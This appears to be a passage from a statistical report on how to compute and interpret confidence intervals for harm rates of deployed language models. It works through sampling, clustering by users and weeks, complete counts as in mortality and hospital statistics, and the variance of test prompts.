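The dispute therefore makes little practical difference to a harm rate within a subgroup, because the linearised formula already uses the denominator obtained in the sample. It matters for subgroup totals and for planning, when the company doesn't yet know how many medical conversations it will find. Even in planning, Deming's allowance for that unknown number would increase the expected variance of the medical rate by only 0.4%.

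### When the incident count really is fixed

In all of these cases, the number of incidents in the sample, k, is random. An analyst can properly treat an observed incident count as fixed in two situations.

In inverse sampling, the company grades conversations in random order until it has found a preset number of incidents. If it stops at the 40th, k is fixed at 40 and n is random. The company knows the relative precision in advance, since the relative standard error is about 1/√40, or 16%, whether incidents are common or rare. But it doesn't know how many conversations it will have to grade. At 20 incidents per 100,000 conversations it would have to grade about 200,000, and at 2 per 100,000 about two million.

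If grading stops at the 40th incident, and that is the 200,000th conversation, the 95% limits on p are 14.3 and 26.7 per 100,000, compared with 14.3 and 27.2 when n is fixed. The point estimate k/n is also slightly too high on average, because the last conversation is always an incident. The unbiased estimate is (k − 1)/(n − 1), which gives 19.5 per 100,000 instead of 20. This correction matters more when the company stops after fewer incidents. If it stopped at the third, 3/n would be about 50% too high on average.

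In the other situation, the analyst compares two models. Suppose each has the same number of conversations, and the grader finds 40 incidents for one and 60 for the other. Nobody fixed the total of 100 in advance, but the analyst can condition on it. If the two models have the same underlying rate and incidents are independent, each of the 100 incidents is equally likely to have come from either model, whatever that rate is. The count for the first model then follows a binomial distribution with 100 trials and probability one-half. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 60, in either direction, is about 0.057.

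Conditioning on the total helps because the total contains almost no information about how the two rates compare, and fixing it removes the unknown common rate from the calculation. A test based on the normal approximation divides the difference of 20 by √100 and gives a p-value of 0.046. A company with a threshold of 0.05 would therefore reach opposite conclusions from this test and the conditional one, which is a good reason to choose the test before looking at the data. The conditional method also gives an interval for the ratio of the two rates, from 0.99 to 2.30. If one model had twice as many conversations as the other, its expected share of the incidents under equal rates would be two-thirds instead of one-half.

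### A ratio can target either kind of rate

When the denominator is random, the estimand could still be either the rate in one month or the underlying tendency. As Knaub explains, the same calculated ratio can be used in a design-based analysis, where x and y both vary with the selection, or in a model-based one, where only y is random.

Suppose the 1,000 conversations came from a month with only 5,000, so that f = 0.2. The standard error is then 1.54 × √0.8, or 1.38 points, for the month's own medical harm rate, but still 1.54 points for the harm rate of the process that produced the month. If the company then grades all 5,000 and finds 50 harmful conversations among 1,000 medical ones, the month's rate is exactly 5%, while the standard error for the process is 0.69 points. That standard error is the same whether the analyst treats the 1,000 medical conversations as fixed or allows that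 the process could have produced 950 or 1,050.

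## What do repeat users, strata and changing weeks do to the interval?

An interval for a model's underlying harm rate can become several times wider when we account for similarities between conversations from the same user or week. In the running example, after full grading, the 95% margin (half the interval's width) is 2.8 per 100,000 if we imagine new conversations and about 14 per 100,000 if we imagine new weeks.

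The formulas for p so far assume that conversations are independent and all have the same probability of being an incident. But one user may repeat a harmful request many times, and a news event or a model update can raise the rate for a whole week. Rubin-Bleuer and Schiopu Kratina (2005), in *On the two-phase framework for joint model and design-based inference*, split the error into the same two gaps used here and explain that the second, K/N − p, always requires assumptions about the process, including some form of independence. Many statisticians avoid the issue by assuming that the sampling fraction is small enough for them to ignore this gap.

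### Sampling separately from each stratum

A company that expects most incidents to be in certain conversations might divide the month's conversations into strata, groups that it samples separately. Suppose an automated filter flags 400 of the million conversations. The company grades all 400 and finds 160 incidents. It then grades a simple random sample of 200,000 from the other 999,600 and finds 8, so it estimates about 40 in that stratum. The estimated rate is again 20 per 100,000.

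Omitting the finite population correction gives the right standard error for p in a simple random sample, but not in a stratified one. Korn and Graubard show that this also works for two-stage samples that select clusters at random and then units at random within them, but not if larger clusters are more likely to be selected.

The reason for the failure with strata takes a few lines of algebra. Stratum h has N_h conversations, of which K_h are incidents, and the company grades n_h of them. Let W_h = N_h/N be the stratum's share of the month, and S_h² the variance of the labels within it. The estimate is the average of the strata's sample rates, weighted by W_h. With the month fixed, its variance is

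Σ W_h² (1 − n_h/N_h) S_h²/n_h = Σ W_h² S_h²/n_h − (1/N) Σ W_h S_h²

To get the variance around p, we add the month's own variance, S²/N. With large strata, S² is almost exactly the average variance within strata plus the variance between them:

S² = Σ W_h S_h² + B, where B = Σ W_h (K_h/N_h − K/N)²

The within-stratum terms cancel, which leaves

Σ W_h² S_h²/n_h + B/N

An analyst who omits the corrections gets the first term but not B/N, the between-stratum variance divided by the population size.

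In the example, the standard error is 1.3 per 100,000 for K/N and 1.9 for p. Omitting the corrections gives 1.7, which is about 9% too small for p because it leaves out variation in the number of flagged conversations. That number would typically vary by about 20 from one imagined month to another. Each flagged conversation adds 0.4 incidents on average, so the omitted variation is about 8 incidents per million conversations. If every imagined month had exactly 400 flagged conversations, there would be no such variation to include.

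Kott, a statistician at the US National Agricultural Statistics Service, warns of the same omission. Under stratified sampling, treating a sample as if it had been drawn with replacement can miss a component of the variance, although some analysts believe it accounts for both stages of chance. Korn and Graubard applied their own variance estimator to the 1987 National Health Interview Survey, a US household survey, and found that the difference from the classical estimators "can be quite large." The simplest remedy for the company is to keep the corrections and add S²/N as a separate term.

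If the strata were the four weeks, B/N would be far too small to matter, because the weekly rates differ by only a few incidents per 100,000 and N is a million. But that calculation still assumes that the process generates each conversation independently.

### Repeat users

Suppose each user has m conversations, and the labels of any two conversations by the same user have correlation ρ. If σ² is the variance of one label, the variance of a user's total number of incidents is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². With independent conversations it would be mσ². The ratio of the two is the design effect:

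design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In general, the design effect is the variance under the actual design divided by the variance for a simple random sample of the same size. *Does sampling using random digit dialling really cost more* uses this definition to compare two telephone surveys on 23 health indicators. For rare incidents, ρ is almost exactly the probability that a user's second conversation is an incident, given that the first one was.

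Suppose the month's conversations come from 100,000 users with ten conversations each, and ρ is 0.05. The company picks 20,000 users at random and grades all their conversations, again 200,000 in total. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so the standard error for p rises from 3.2 to 3.8 per 100,000. Potthoff, Woodbury and Manton (1992) call the sample size divided by the design effect the equivalent sample size. Here it is about 138,000, so the 200,000 conversations are as informative as 138,000 independent ones.

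Sampling conversations rather than users at random reduces the problem. A typical sampled conversation then has only 1.8 others by the same user in the sample, so the design effect is 1.09. But the design effect grows as the company grades more conversations, and returns to 1.45 when it grades the whole month.

Real users are much less uniform. Suppose 1,000 of the users have 505 conversations each and the other 99,000 have five. The average is still ten, but the m in the formula has to be the average over conversations, not over users, and that is about 257. With the same ρ and full grading, the design effect is 13.8, and the 95% margin for p is about 10 per 100,000 instead of 2.8. A company that reports only its average number of conversations per user therefore hasn't given readers enough information to judge the effect of clustering. (The same formula applies to test prompts that share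 a template.)

### An interval for few incidents in clustered data

The Clopper–Pearson limits assume independent conversations, while the normal approximation works badly when there are few incidents. *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998) adapts the Clopper–Pearson method to survey data, and statisticians now call the result the Korn–Graubard interval. The analyst:

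1. estimates the rate and its variance with a method that allows for clusters
2. divides rate × (1 − rate) by that variance to get the equivalent sample size, and reduces it further if there are few clusters
3. multiplies the equivalent sample size by the rate to get an equivalent count, which need not be a whole number
4. puts both numbers into the Clopper–Pearson formula

For the sample of 20,000 users, the equivalent sample size is about 138,000 and the equivalent count is 27.6 instead of 40. The 95% limits are 13.2 and 29.0 per 100,000, compared with 14.3 and 27.2 for independent conversations.

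The method depends on the estimated variance, which is least reliable when incidents are few. Five incidents may well come from five different users even if repeat offences are common, and the data would then show almost no clustering. With no incidents at all, the estimated variance is zero, and the usual convention is to use the actual sample size, which can give an upper limit that is much too low. For a sample of 5,000 conversations with no incidents, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.06%. If those conversations came from 500 users, and each user's conversations were either all harmful or all harmless, the company would have only 500 independent observations and the limit would be 0.6%.

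### When the sample includes every cluster

Standard formulas can miss much more of the variance if the sample includes every cluster but only a small part of each. Graubard and Korn warn of such underestimates. They estimate means and regression coefficients from the 1987 household survey, a 1986 survey of hospital discharges and the third National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey.

The US National Inpatient Sample contains about 20% of discharges from nearly all hospitals. *Calculating National Inpatient Sample (NIS) Variances for Data Years 2012 and Later* (Houchens, Ross and Elixhauser, 2015) gives a variance formula with one term for differences between hospitals and another for differences between patients within a hospital. If the sample includes every hospital, the formula multiplies the between-hospital term by zero. This is correct for that year's total, since no other choice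 of hospitals was possible. The remaining term shrinks as the number of patients grows, and with millions of records it can be tiny. But if the hospitals are outcomes of a process that would produce hospitals with different rates on another run, the total variance also includes the between-hospital variance divided by the number of hospitals. Sampling more patients from each hospital doesn't reduce that addition.

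Houchens and colleagues therefore recommend setting the sampling fractions to zero for conclusions about a future year or about policy, which brings the between-hospital term back. In their worked example, they estimate 528,030 discharges for diabetes with complications in 2012, with a standard error of 5,452. If discharges were independent, the standard error would be about 1,600. Most of the difference arises because some hospitals treat far more of these patients than others. For the share of these patients who died in hospital (0.553%), the standard error is 0.0231 percentage points, almost the same as the 0.0228 for independent patients. The effect of clustering can thus differ greatly between quantities estimated from the same data.

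They also suggest multiplying the standard errors by 0.894 (the square root of 0.8) if the analyst wants the rate or total for 2012 itself. That works for the death rate. For the number of discharges, it gives a standard error of about 4,900, but by their own formula it should be about 1,400 if the sample includes every hospital, because then only the sampling of patients within hospitals adds error.

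The relevant fraction is the share of clusters that are sampled. Karim (2026), in *Finite-population inference for cross-fitted estimators of treatment contrasts in stratified multistage surveys*, shows that, for comparisons between groups, the gap between the two estimands becomes negligible relative to the standard error as this share approaches zero. Some of the health-facility surveys Karim discusses try to include every facility, and omitting the correction there makes the standard errors too large for the finite population. When Karim repeatedly resampled records from three such surveys in Malawi and Haiti, the reported standard errors were on average 4% to 20% larger than the actual variation of the estimates.

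For a deployed model, weeks can take the place of hospitals. A sample spread over the month includes conversations from all four weeks, so the usual formula has no term for differences between them. In the running example, the weekly rates of 24, 10, 30 and 16 per 100,000 have a variance of 77.3. If every conversation had the same probability of being an incident, we would expect a variance of about 8. The design effect is therefore about 9.7, and the remaining 69.3 is our estimate of the real variance between weeks. The implied correlation between two conversations in the same week is only 0.000035, but it has a large effect because each week has 250,000 conversations.

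The average over four weeks has a quarter of that between-week variance, or 17.3. With 200,000 graded conversations, adding 17.3 to the earlier variance of 10 raises the standard error from 3.2 to 5.2 per 100,000. Suppose a larger company has 100 million conversations a month and the same weekly rates. If it grades one million of them, the usual standard error is 1.4 per 100,000. Allowing for variation between weeks roughly triples that to 4.4, even though the company grades only 1% of its conversations.

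### From four weeks to a long-run rate

Now suppose the company has graded the whole month. The rate of 20 per 100,000 is then exact for that month, and the binomial margin of 2.8 describes a process with a constant p. The weekly counts of 60, 25, 75 and 40 are strong evidence against such a process, which would produce counts at least this uneven in only about two months per million.

We could instead treat the four weeks as a random sample of the weeks the process might produce. The estimand is then the long-run average of the weekly rates. The standard deviation of the four rates is √77.3, or 8.8, so the standard error of their average is 8.8/√4 = 4.4. Because four values give only a rough estimate of the true spread, we take the multiplier from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is 3.18 instead of 1.96. The margin is 3.18 × 4.4, or about 14, and the interval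 runs from 6 to 34 per 100,000. This calculation doesn't need ρ or the number of conversations, because the weekly rates already contain the variation from both levels.

The t interval is symmetric and assumes that weekly rates are roughly normal. The Korn–Graubard method, with weeks as clusters, gives about 9 to 40 instead. The two intervals differ by more than the binomial margin.

Both intervals assume that the weeks are comparable and independent, with no trend. A week when the company changed the model's instructions, or when schools reopened after a holiday, may not be comparable with the rest. If weeks with high rates tend to follow one another, four weeks contain less information than the formula implies. Rates can also change while a model is in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that the median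 variation within a deployment exceeded that between adjacent deployments.

Four weeks of data are too few to test these assumptions well. A straight line through the weekly rates falls by 0.4 per 100,000 each week, but the 95% margin on that slope is about 21, so the data are compatible with a steep rise or a steep fall. The estimated spread is almost as uncertain. Even if the weekly rates are independent and normally distributed, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation runs from 5 to 33. For a claim about the long run, the margin of 14 is much more realistic than 2.8, but a company shouldn't present it as a precise measure of uncertainty.

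### Next month's rate is another estimand

A company may also want to forecast the rate in the next four weeks. This is neither K/N, which belongs to a month that is over, nor the long-run average, because next month will have its own good and bad weeks. An interval for it is called a prediction interval, and its error again has two parts:

last month's rate − next month's rate = (last month's rate − long-run average) + (long-run average − next month's rate)

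If both months have four independent weeks from the same process, each month's average has a variance of 77.3/4, or 19.3. The standard error of the forecast is √(19.3 + 19.3) = 6.2, and multiplying by 3.18 gives a margin of about 20. The company could expect anything from almost no incidents to about 40 per 100,000. Even with a constant p and independent conversations, the forecast margin would be 3.9, not 2.8, because next month's count also varies by chance.

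More weeks of data narrow the margin for the long-run average much more than the margin for the forecast. With 52 comparable weeks and the same spread, the margin for the long-run average would fall from 14 to about 2.4. The margin for the next four weeks would fall only from 20 to about 9, because past data can't reduce the variation in future weeks.

The table shows the margins after full grading, at a rate of 20 per 100,000 in every case. The row for users assumes ten conversations per user and ρ = 0.05.

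| What the imagined repetition redraws | What the interval should cover | 95% margin per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Last month's rate, K/N | 0 |
| Conversations | Underlying rate | 2.8 |
| Users, with their conversations | Underlying rate | 3.3 |
| Weeks, with everything in them | Long-run average of weekly rates | 14 |
| Last month's weeks and next month's | Next month's rate | 20 |

An analyst could call any of the margins 2.8, 3.3 and 14 a "superpopulation" margin, so the term is incomplete unless the analyst also states whether the imagined repetition redraws conversations, users or weeks. Similarly, Houchens and colleagues' advice to set the sampling fractions to zero allows for different hospitals and patients, but not for changes in rates from year to year, because a single year of data contains no information about the size of those changes.

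Whether to redraw the weeks depends on the decision the interval will inform. If a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a model during the same four weeks, it may not need to redraw the weeks to compare them, because an event that raises both rates by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged. But if it is deciding how many reviewers it needs for next month's incidents, variation between weeks accounts for most of the uncertainty.

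## Does a complete count of incidents still need an interval?

A company that grades every conversation in a month can state how many incidents occurred without an interval for sampling error. It still has to allow for chance if it uses the count to judge the model or predict its behaviour. Since at least 1941, statisticians who work with censuses, deaths and hospital records have debated whether complete counts need intervals. Such intervals are now standard in mortality statistics, but critics doubt that they always refer to anything real.

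### The census as a sample

Deming and Stephan (1941), in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, accept that a census has to be complete for its legal purpose of counting the population on a particular date. But they argue that as a basis for scientific generalizations and decisions, "a census is only a sample," because the conclusions concern the future and the data describe the past.

W. Edwards Deming, then the US Census Bureau's mathematical adviser, made the same argument about factories in *Some thoughts on statistical inference* (1941). Engineers who test everything a factory made last month still have only a sample of what the same machines could have made under the same conditions. Even a perfect census describes just one of the many populations that the same social and economic causes could have produced, so when the aim is to generalize, a complete count is still a sample,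 only larger than a partial count.

His example of a prediction is a certificate from the National Bureau of Standards. The Bureau could repeat its measurements of a 10-ohm resistor to within about one part in a million, but it certified the value only to within 0.005%, a range 50 times as wide. This was partly because the certificate had to hold after the resistor went back to its owner. If a resistor was too poor for such a prediction, the Bureau could instead report how it had behaved in the laboratory. A count of March's incidents is like that report, but a claim that the model is safe enough to keep in use is a prediction, like the certificate.

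Deming later called these two uses of data enumerative and analytic. His 1953 paper on the distinction gives separate sampling variances for them, according to a summary by the Deming Cooperative. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), he distinguishes them by what people will act on. In an enumerative study, people act on the material they have counted. A buyer decides what to pay for a shipload of ore, or Congress allots seats according to how many people live in an area, whatever their reasons for living there. In an analytic study, people act on the process that produced the material, for example by choosing between two drugs or two varieties of wheat. By Deming's test, a study is enumerative if examining 100% of the material would answer its question. From a complete count of incidents, the company would learn how many affected people to contact, but the count would not settle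 whether to replace the model.

An interval doesn't settle that either, Deming argues, because the conditions of the future are unknown and so nobody can calculate the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic problem. An airline once wrote to him that nine of its aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service, and he asked how past tests could cover all future conditions. In another case, two years of tests on a railway found little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of ore per car. The engineers and accountants could use this finding because their knowledge of the railway made them confident that the pattern would continue. Statistical theory could not have given them that confidence.

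Some quality-control specialists reject confidence intervals for analytic studies altogether. Hunter's *Enumerative and Analytic Studies* quotes Lloyd Provost's view that confidence intervals suit enumerative studies, while a constantly changing population calls for repeated samples and graphs over time. One such graph is the control chart, which marks the range that a stable process would rarely leave. The weekly counts of 60, 25, 75 and 40 incidents average 50. If they came from a stable process with independent incidents, their standard deviation would be √50, or about 7. The usual limits, three standard deviations either side of the average, are 29 and 71. The counts of 25 and 75 fall outside them, so an analyst using the chart would investigate those weeks before calculating a long-run average.

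The order of the weeks also matters. As Deming notes, rearranging the data does not change the mean or the variance. If the weekly counts had risen steadily from 25 to 40, 60 and 75, the interval would be the same as for the actual sequence, but the rise would need a different response.

These are good reasons not to treat an interval as the full uncertainty about the future, but it can still provide a minimum for that uncertainty. If chance alone would make the count vary by about 14 from month to month, then an increase from 200 to 210 is weak evidence that the model has become worse.

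### How death statistics treat a complete count

The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) has a long-established procedure for this problem. Its mortality figures come from complete counts, so they have no sampling error. In *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues still treat the number of deaths as one of many totals that the same conditions might have produced. In this report's terms, they calculate an interval for p even though they know K/N.

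The method assumes that the number of deaths D follows a Poisson distribution, with standard deviation √D, and that the population is fixed. The standard error of the death rate R is therefore R/√D. For 200 incidents among a million conversations, this gives the same 1.4 per 100,000 as the binomial calculation for a fully graded month.

For fewer than 100 deaths, NCHS uses the gamma distribution, a continuous distribution closely related to the Poisson. For D deaths, the lower 95% limit on the expected number is the 2.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with shape D and scale 1. The upper limit is the 97.5th percentile with shape D + 1 and the same scale. These are the exact Poisson limits used earlier for 40 incidents, in a form a spreadsheet can compute.

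In one of the agency's examples, 50 deaths among American Indian and Alaska Native girls aged 1 to 4 give a rate of 39.5 per 100,000. The confidence limits for a count of 50 are 37.1 and 65.9 deaths, which are 0.742 and 1.318 times the count. Multiplying the rate by the same factors gives limits of 29.3 and 52.1 per 100,000.

Kochanek and colleagues then write that the "actual death rate" has a 95 in 100 chance of lying between these limits. This wording is misleading because the rate that actually occurred was 39.5, and the interval is for the underlying risk of death. Readers could wrongly conclude that the agency was unsure how many girls had died.

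The purpose is clearer when the agency compares two groups. Asian girls of the same age have a rate of 20.1 per 100,000, based on 86 deaths, with limits of 16.1 and 24.8. Nobody needs a test to learn that 39.5 is higher than 20.1. The open question is whether groups with equal underlying risks could easily have produced such different rates, and the intervals suggest not, since they don't overlap. (Overlapping intervals would not show the opposite, as Kochanek and colleagues warn, because two rates can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap slightly.)

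NCHS also withholds rates that it considers too unreliable. For data through 2022, it replaced a rate with an asterisk if there were fewer than 20 deaths. Starting with the 2023 data, it has required at least 10 deaths and an interval no wider than 160% of the rate. With a fixed population, a count of 10 gives a relative width of about 136%, so the width rule removes only rates that have another source of uncertainty. Many categories of harm could have fewer than 10 incidents a month. Their rates would be unreliable guides to the model's tendency, even though a small count of incidents is no less certain than a large one.

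For infant mortality, NCHS treats the number of births as random, as well as the number of deaths. With D deaths and B births, the standard error is the rate times √(1/D + 1/B). This formula assumes that deaths and births vary independently, but they tend to rise and fall together, so the standard error is somewhat too large. For 200 incidents in a million conversations, using this formula instead of treating the number of conversations as fixed would increase the standard error by only 0.01%.

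The method's weak point is the Poisson assumption. Kochanek and colleagues describe Poisson variances as reasonable and conservative, citing a 1986 paper by the statistician David Brillinger. Poisson variances are conservative in that they are slightly larger than binomial variances, but they are too small if the underlying rate changes from year to year.

In *The Natural Variability of Vital Rates and Associated Statistics* (1986), Brillinger first assumes that births occur at random times and that people's lifetimes are independent. The number of deaths and the midyear population then jointly follow a Poisson distribution. He then considers a "doubly stochastic" model, in which the period's underlying rate is random and the number of deaths is also random given that rate. Brillinger applied such models to deaths among Canadian women, and allowing for the extra variation substantially improved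 the fit.

### Disagreement among those who count every case

Epidemiologists often report an interval with a complete count and explain why only briefly. *Cardiometabolic deaths in premenopausal black and white women*, a recent US study, describes this as standard practice and specifies that its intervals reflect random variation in the number of deaths. *Reducing inequities in maternal and child health in rural Guatemala* covers a small area where local staff registered all births and deaths. The researchers concede that "in a sense" they need no intervals, but calculate them because small numbers are unstable. National Records of Scotland's *Fluctuations in and possible unreliability of death statistics for small areas* is explicit that the estimand is the usual annual number, and warns that one year's figure may be a poor guide to it.

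Muscatello and Phillips (2003), in *Don't forget the Poisson distribution*, disagreed about whether a complete count should have an interval. Phillips had co-written a paper with a hypothetical disease register, in which researchers counted all 8,650 cases in one year. The paper stated that no random process was involved. Muscatello objected that the number of cases varies from year to year, and calculated a Poisson interval of 8,467 to 8,833. Phillips replied that his researchers were making a claim about one year only, for which the range of possible results had "collapsed into a particular value." He said the interval would be suitable for an average over many years, if the cases did follow a Poisson distribution.

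Phillips was right about his own example, and Muscatello's interval answers another reasonable question. Phillips also doubted the Poisson assumption for contagious diseases and for those that depend on a shared exposure such as the weather. Harmful requests can spread similarly, for instance when users share a method for getting around a model's safeguards. He added that errors in measuring cases could be about five times as large as the Poisson error. Measurement error is also a problem with automated graders.

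*Changes in Life Expectancy Between 2019 and 2020*, which compares the United States with 21 other countries, rejects conventional intervals for a similar reason. They would be widest for small countries like Denmark, whose death counts are often more trustworthy than those of the United States. The paper instead adds 10% random uncertainty to the death rates and simulates 50,000 life tables for each country. This is sensible for describing errors in the provisional 2020 data, but it does not measure how much Denmark's life expectancy varies by chance.

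The period of interest can also include data that the analyst has already counted. *Using Re-Sampling Methods in Mortality Studies* argues that treating the number of deaths as purely random makes intervals too wide for forecasts over a limited number of further years. This holds if the final figure will include the deaths counted so far. Suppose a company has graded all conversations from the first nine months of the year and found 1,800 incidents. If traffic and the underlying rate p are constant, the relative standard error is 2.4% for p but 1.2% for the full year's rate, because the incident count for three-quarters of the year is already fixed. The finite population correction applies here even though the company has graded every conversation so far.

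### Rating hospitals on all their patients

Hospital ratings are perhaps the closest parallel to harm rates for deployed models. Small hospitals and nursing homes may have too few eligible patients in a year for precise comparisons. An analyst who has data on most or all of those patients could apply the finite population correction and get much smaller standard errors. Elliott, Zaslavsky and Cleary (2006) argue in *Are Finite Population Corrections Appropriate When Profiling Institutions?* that these standard errors misrepresent how reliable the ratings are.

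Someone choosing a hospital wants to know how well it will treat future patients. With data on every past patient, the standard error after a finite population correction would be zero, and even the smallest difference between two hospitals would appear conclusive. Small hospitals would tend to fill both the top and the bottom of a ranking, because their rates vary most by chance.

Elliott and colleagues consider moving averages and hierarchical models instead of the correction. A moving average combines several periods. Suppose one small product, among many that use a company's models, had 5 incidents in 10,000 conversations this month, or 50 per 100,000. If it had 2 and 1 incidents in the previous two months, with equal traffic, the three-month average is 27 per 100,000. The average is more stable than a single month's rate but takes longer to show a real change. If an update caused this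 month's increase, two-thirds of the data in the average come from before it.

A hierarchical model estimates all the products' rates together and pulls each one towards the group's average. The pull is stronger for products with less data. Suppose the underlying rates have an average of 20 per 100,000 and a standard deviation of 10, so their variance is 100. At the average rate, chance alone would give a product with 10,000 conversations a variance of about 200. The product's own data then get a weight of 100/(100 + 200), or one-third, and its estimated rate is

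20 + ⅓ × (50 − 20) = 30 per 100,000

This is a better guess than 50 if the company knows nothing else about the product. About one in twenty average products of this size would have five or more incidents in a given month, so in a large group some will look bad by chance. But if the product serves teenagers or has just received an update, the company has reason to expect a different rate, and pulling the estimate towards the average could hide a real problem. Neither method changes the finite-population rate of 50 per 100,000.

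Rating a model serves a similar purpose to rating a hospital, since a company choosing between two versions of a model also cares about future cases. Data can also be scarce for both, if we count incidents instead of conversations. A model with a million conversations a month may have only three incidents of a particular kind, which is as little information as a small hospital has about a rare complication.

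The comparison with hospitals is weaker in other respects. A hospital's staff and equipment change gradually, while a company can keep a model version unchanged for months and then replace it overnight. The model's users may change faster than a hospital's patients, and some of them search for weaknesses. Hierarchical models also work best with many comparable units. A rating agency may rate thousands of hospitals, but a company with three model versions has little basis for estimating how much versions differ. The company would do better to apply the method to products, languages or types of harm.

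None of these methods corrects for differences between patients or between users. A model whose users make more dangerous requests may have more incidents than an equally safe model, just as a hospital with sicker patients may have more deaths than an equally good hospital. Because p depends on both the model and its users, even a very narrow interval for p isn't enough to attribute a difference to the model alone.

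### When no more data could exist

In *Statistical Inference for Apparent Populations*, Berk, Western and Weiss (1995) discuss the common practice in sociology of applying statistical inference to datasets that aren't samples in the usual sense. These datasets contain all the data there are for the question being studied, and nobody could collect more even in principle. Berk and colleagues call such a dataset an apparent population. An example is a dataset covering all 50 US states in a particular year.

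The 95% in a confidence interval refers to repetitions of a random procedure. A company that has graded 200,000 of a million conversations could draw another 200,000, so the repetitions are real possibilities. If it has graded every conversation from March, it can't draw another March, and the repetitions exist only in the analyst's model. If that model doesn't correspond to anything in the world, neither does p, although the calculation will still produce an interval.

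The running example partly supports this objection, because the margin ranges from 2.8 to 14 per 100,000 depending on what the analyst imagines redrawing, and no random draw by the company determines which choice is correct. Berk and Freedman (2001) observe in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* that researchers usually want to generalize from their data to some larger context. As their title implies, anyone who does so should treat the assumptions as factual claims that could be wrong.

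One reply is that a deployed model rarely meets the definition of an apparent population. If the model stays in use, April's conversations will show whether March's interval was a useful guide. The definition fits better if the company has retired the model, or if the question concerns a single event, such as a particular election week.

Another reply is specific to language models, which usually generate text by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment at random, with probabilities that the model calculates. The same request can therefore lead to a harmful response on one occasion and a harmless one on another. This random process is real, and the company can repeat it by rerunning the model on the same requests with the same settings.

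It can even measure how much the mechanism contributes to the uncertainty. Suppose each conversation has one request, and let pᵢ be the probability that the response to request i is an incident. If the requests are fixed and the random choices are independent, the variance of the month's incident count is

Var(K, requests fixed) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = Σ pᵢ − Σ pᵢ²

The company doesn't know the individual probabilities, but it can rerun the 200 requests that led to incidents. Request i leads to an incident both times with probability pᵢ², so the expected number of repeated incidents is Σ pᵢ². If a share s of the 200 lead to an incident again, the variance of the incident count is therefore about 200 × (1 − s).

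If half of the incidents recur, the variance is 100 and the 95% margin is 2.0 per 100,000. If 90% recur, the margin is 0.9, because most incidents come from requests that reliably produce harmful responses, and the number of incidents depends mainly on how many people make such requests. If almost none recur, the incidents are rare accidents spread over many ordinary requests, and the margin is close to the binomial 2.8. These margins are for the rate we would expect from exactly the same requests, which is a narrower estimand than p. Longer conversations are harder to repeat, because a different response could have changed what the user wrote next.

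No comparable mechanism determines which users arrive. People come to the model because of a news story, a school assignment or a friend's recommendation, and nobody selects them at random from a larger population. An analyst can still treat them as a random sample from a hypothetical infinite population, an idea from Fisher, but this is an assumption. When half of the incidents recur, the binomial variance of 200 consists of 100 from the model's random choices and 100 from the assumed randomness in the requests. No known chance mechanism produces the extra variation between weeks either.

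A company can introduce randomness itself by randomly assigning users to two versions of the model. Deming considers medical experiments on whichever patients happen to attend a particular clinic. He argues that if the researchers assign treatments at random, they can conclude that the treatments differ, with a calculable probability of being wrong, even if they never treat similar patients again. Random assignment would similarly justify an interval for the difference between the two versions among March's users, but it wouldn't establish whether the difference would be as large among April's users.

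## Are test prompts a fixed set or a sample?

Test prompts are a fixed set if the evaluator wants to know how often a model responds harmfully to those particular prompts, and a sample if they represent other prompts like them. In a test of 100 prompts with 10 responses each, the standard error of the harm rate can be 0.5 percentage points if the prompts are a fixed set and 1.6 points if they are a sample.

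The examples so far have mostly used logs of conversations with users. Companies also test models before release by running them on a list of prompts, many of which ask for something harmful, and grading the responses. They can usually afford to run the whole list. Unlike a complete count of last month's logs, though, a full run doesn't determine the number of incidents, because the model's responses are partly random and a second run can give a different number.

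For a fixed list, the estimand is the average of the prompts' harm probabilities, pᵢ. If the list represents a wider class of prompts, the estimand is the average harm probability in that class.

### Variance between and within prompts

Suppose the list has J prompts and the model responds T times to each, independently. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance of a single response's label, is the within-prompt variance, V_w. The harm probabilities also differ from prompt to prompt, and their variance is the between-prompt variance, V_b. The variance of the test's harm rate is then

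- V_w/(J × T) for the fixed list
- V_b/J + V_w/(J × T) for the wider class, if the prompts are independent draws from it.

Now suppose that 10 of 100 prompts have a harm probability of 0.5 and the other 90 have a harm probability of zero. With 10 responses to each prompt, we expect 50 incidents in 1,000 responses, a rate of 5%. V_w is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and V_b is 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0225. The standard error for the fixed list is √(0.025/1,000), or 0.5 percentage points. For the wider class, it is √(0.0225/100 + 0.025/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, because another draw of 100 prompts might include 6 or 14 with a harm probability of 0.5.

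Treating all 1,000 responses as independent gives a binomial standard error of 0.69 points, which is wrong for both estimands. It is too large for the fixed list because it treats stable differences between prompts as chance, and too small for the wider class because the responses come from only 100 prompts, each of which acts as a cluster. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem for 16 models run five times on each of 99 programming problems. For the median model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

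The table shows standard errors in percentage points for tests with the same mix of prompts.

| Test | Fixed list | Wider class |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1 response each | 1.58 | 2.18 |
| 100 prompts, 10 responses each | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| 100 prompts, 100 responses each | 0.16 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 response each | 0.50 | 0.69 |

With enough responses per prompt, an evaluator can make the estimate for the fixed list as precise as they like. For the wider class, the standard error can't fall below 1.5 points with only 100 prompts, and using the same 1,000 responses on 1,000 different prompts is much better. In the programming test, Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model. The models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so repetition had little randomness to average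 out.

Separating the two parts of the variance still requires more than one response per prompt. If 100 prompts with one response each give five incidents, the standard error for the fixed list could be zero, if five prompts always lead to harm and the others never do, or 2.2 percentage points, if every prompt has a 5% probability of harm.

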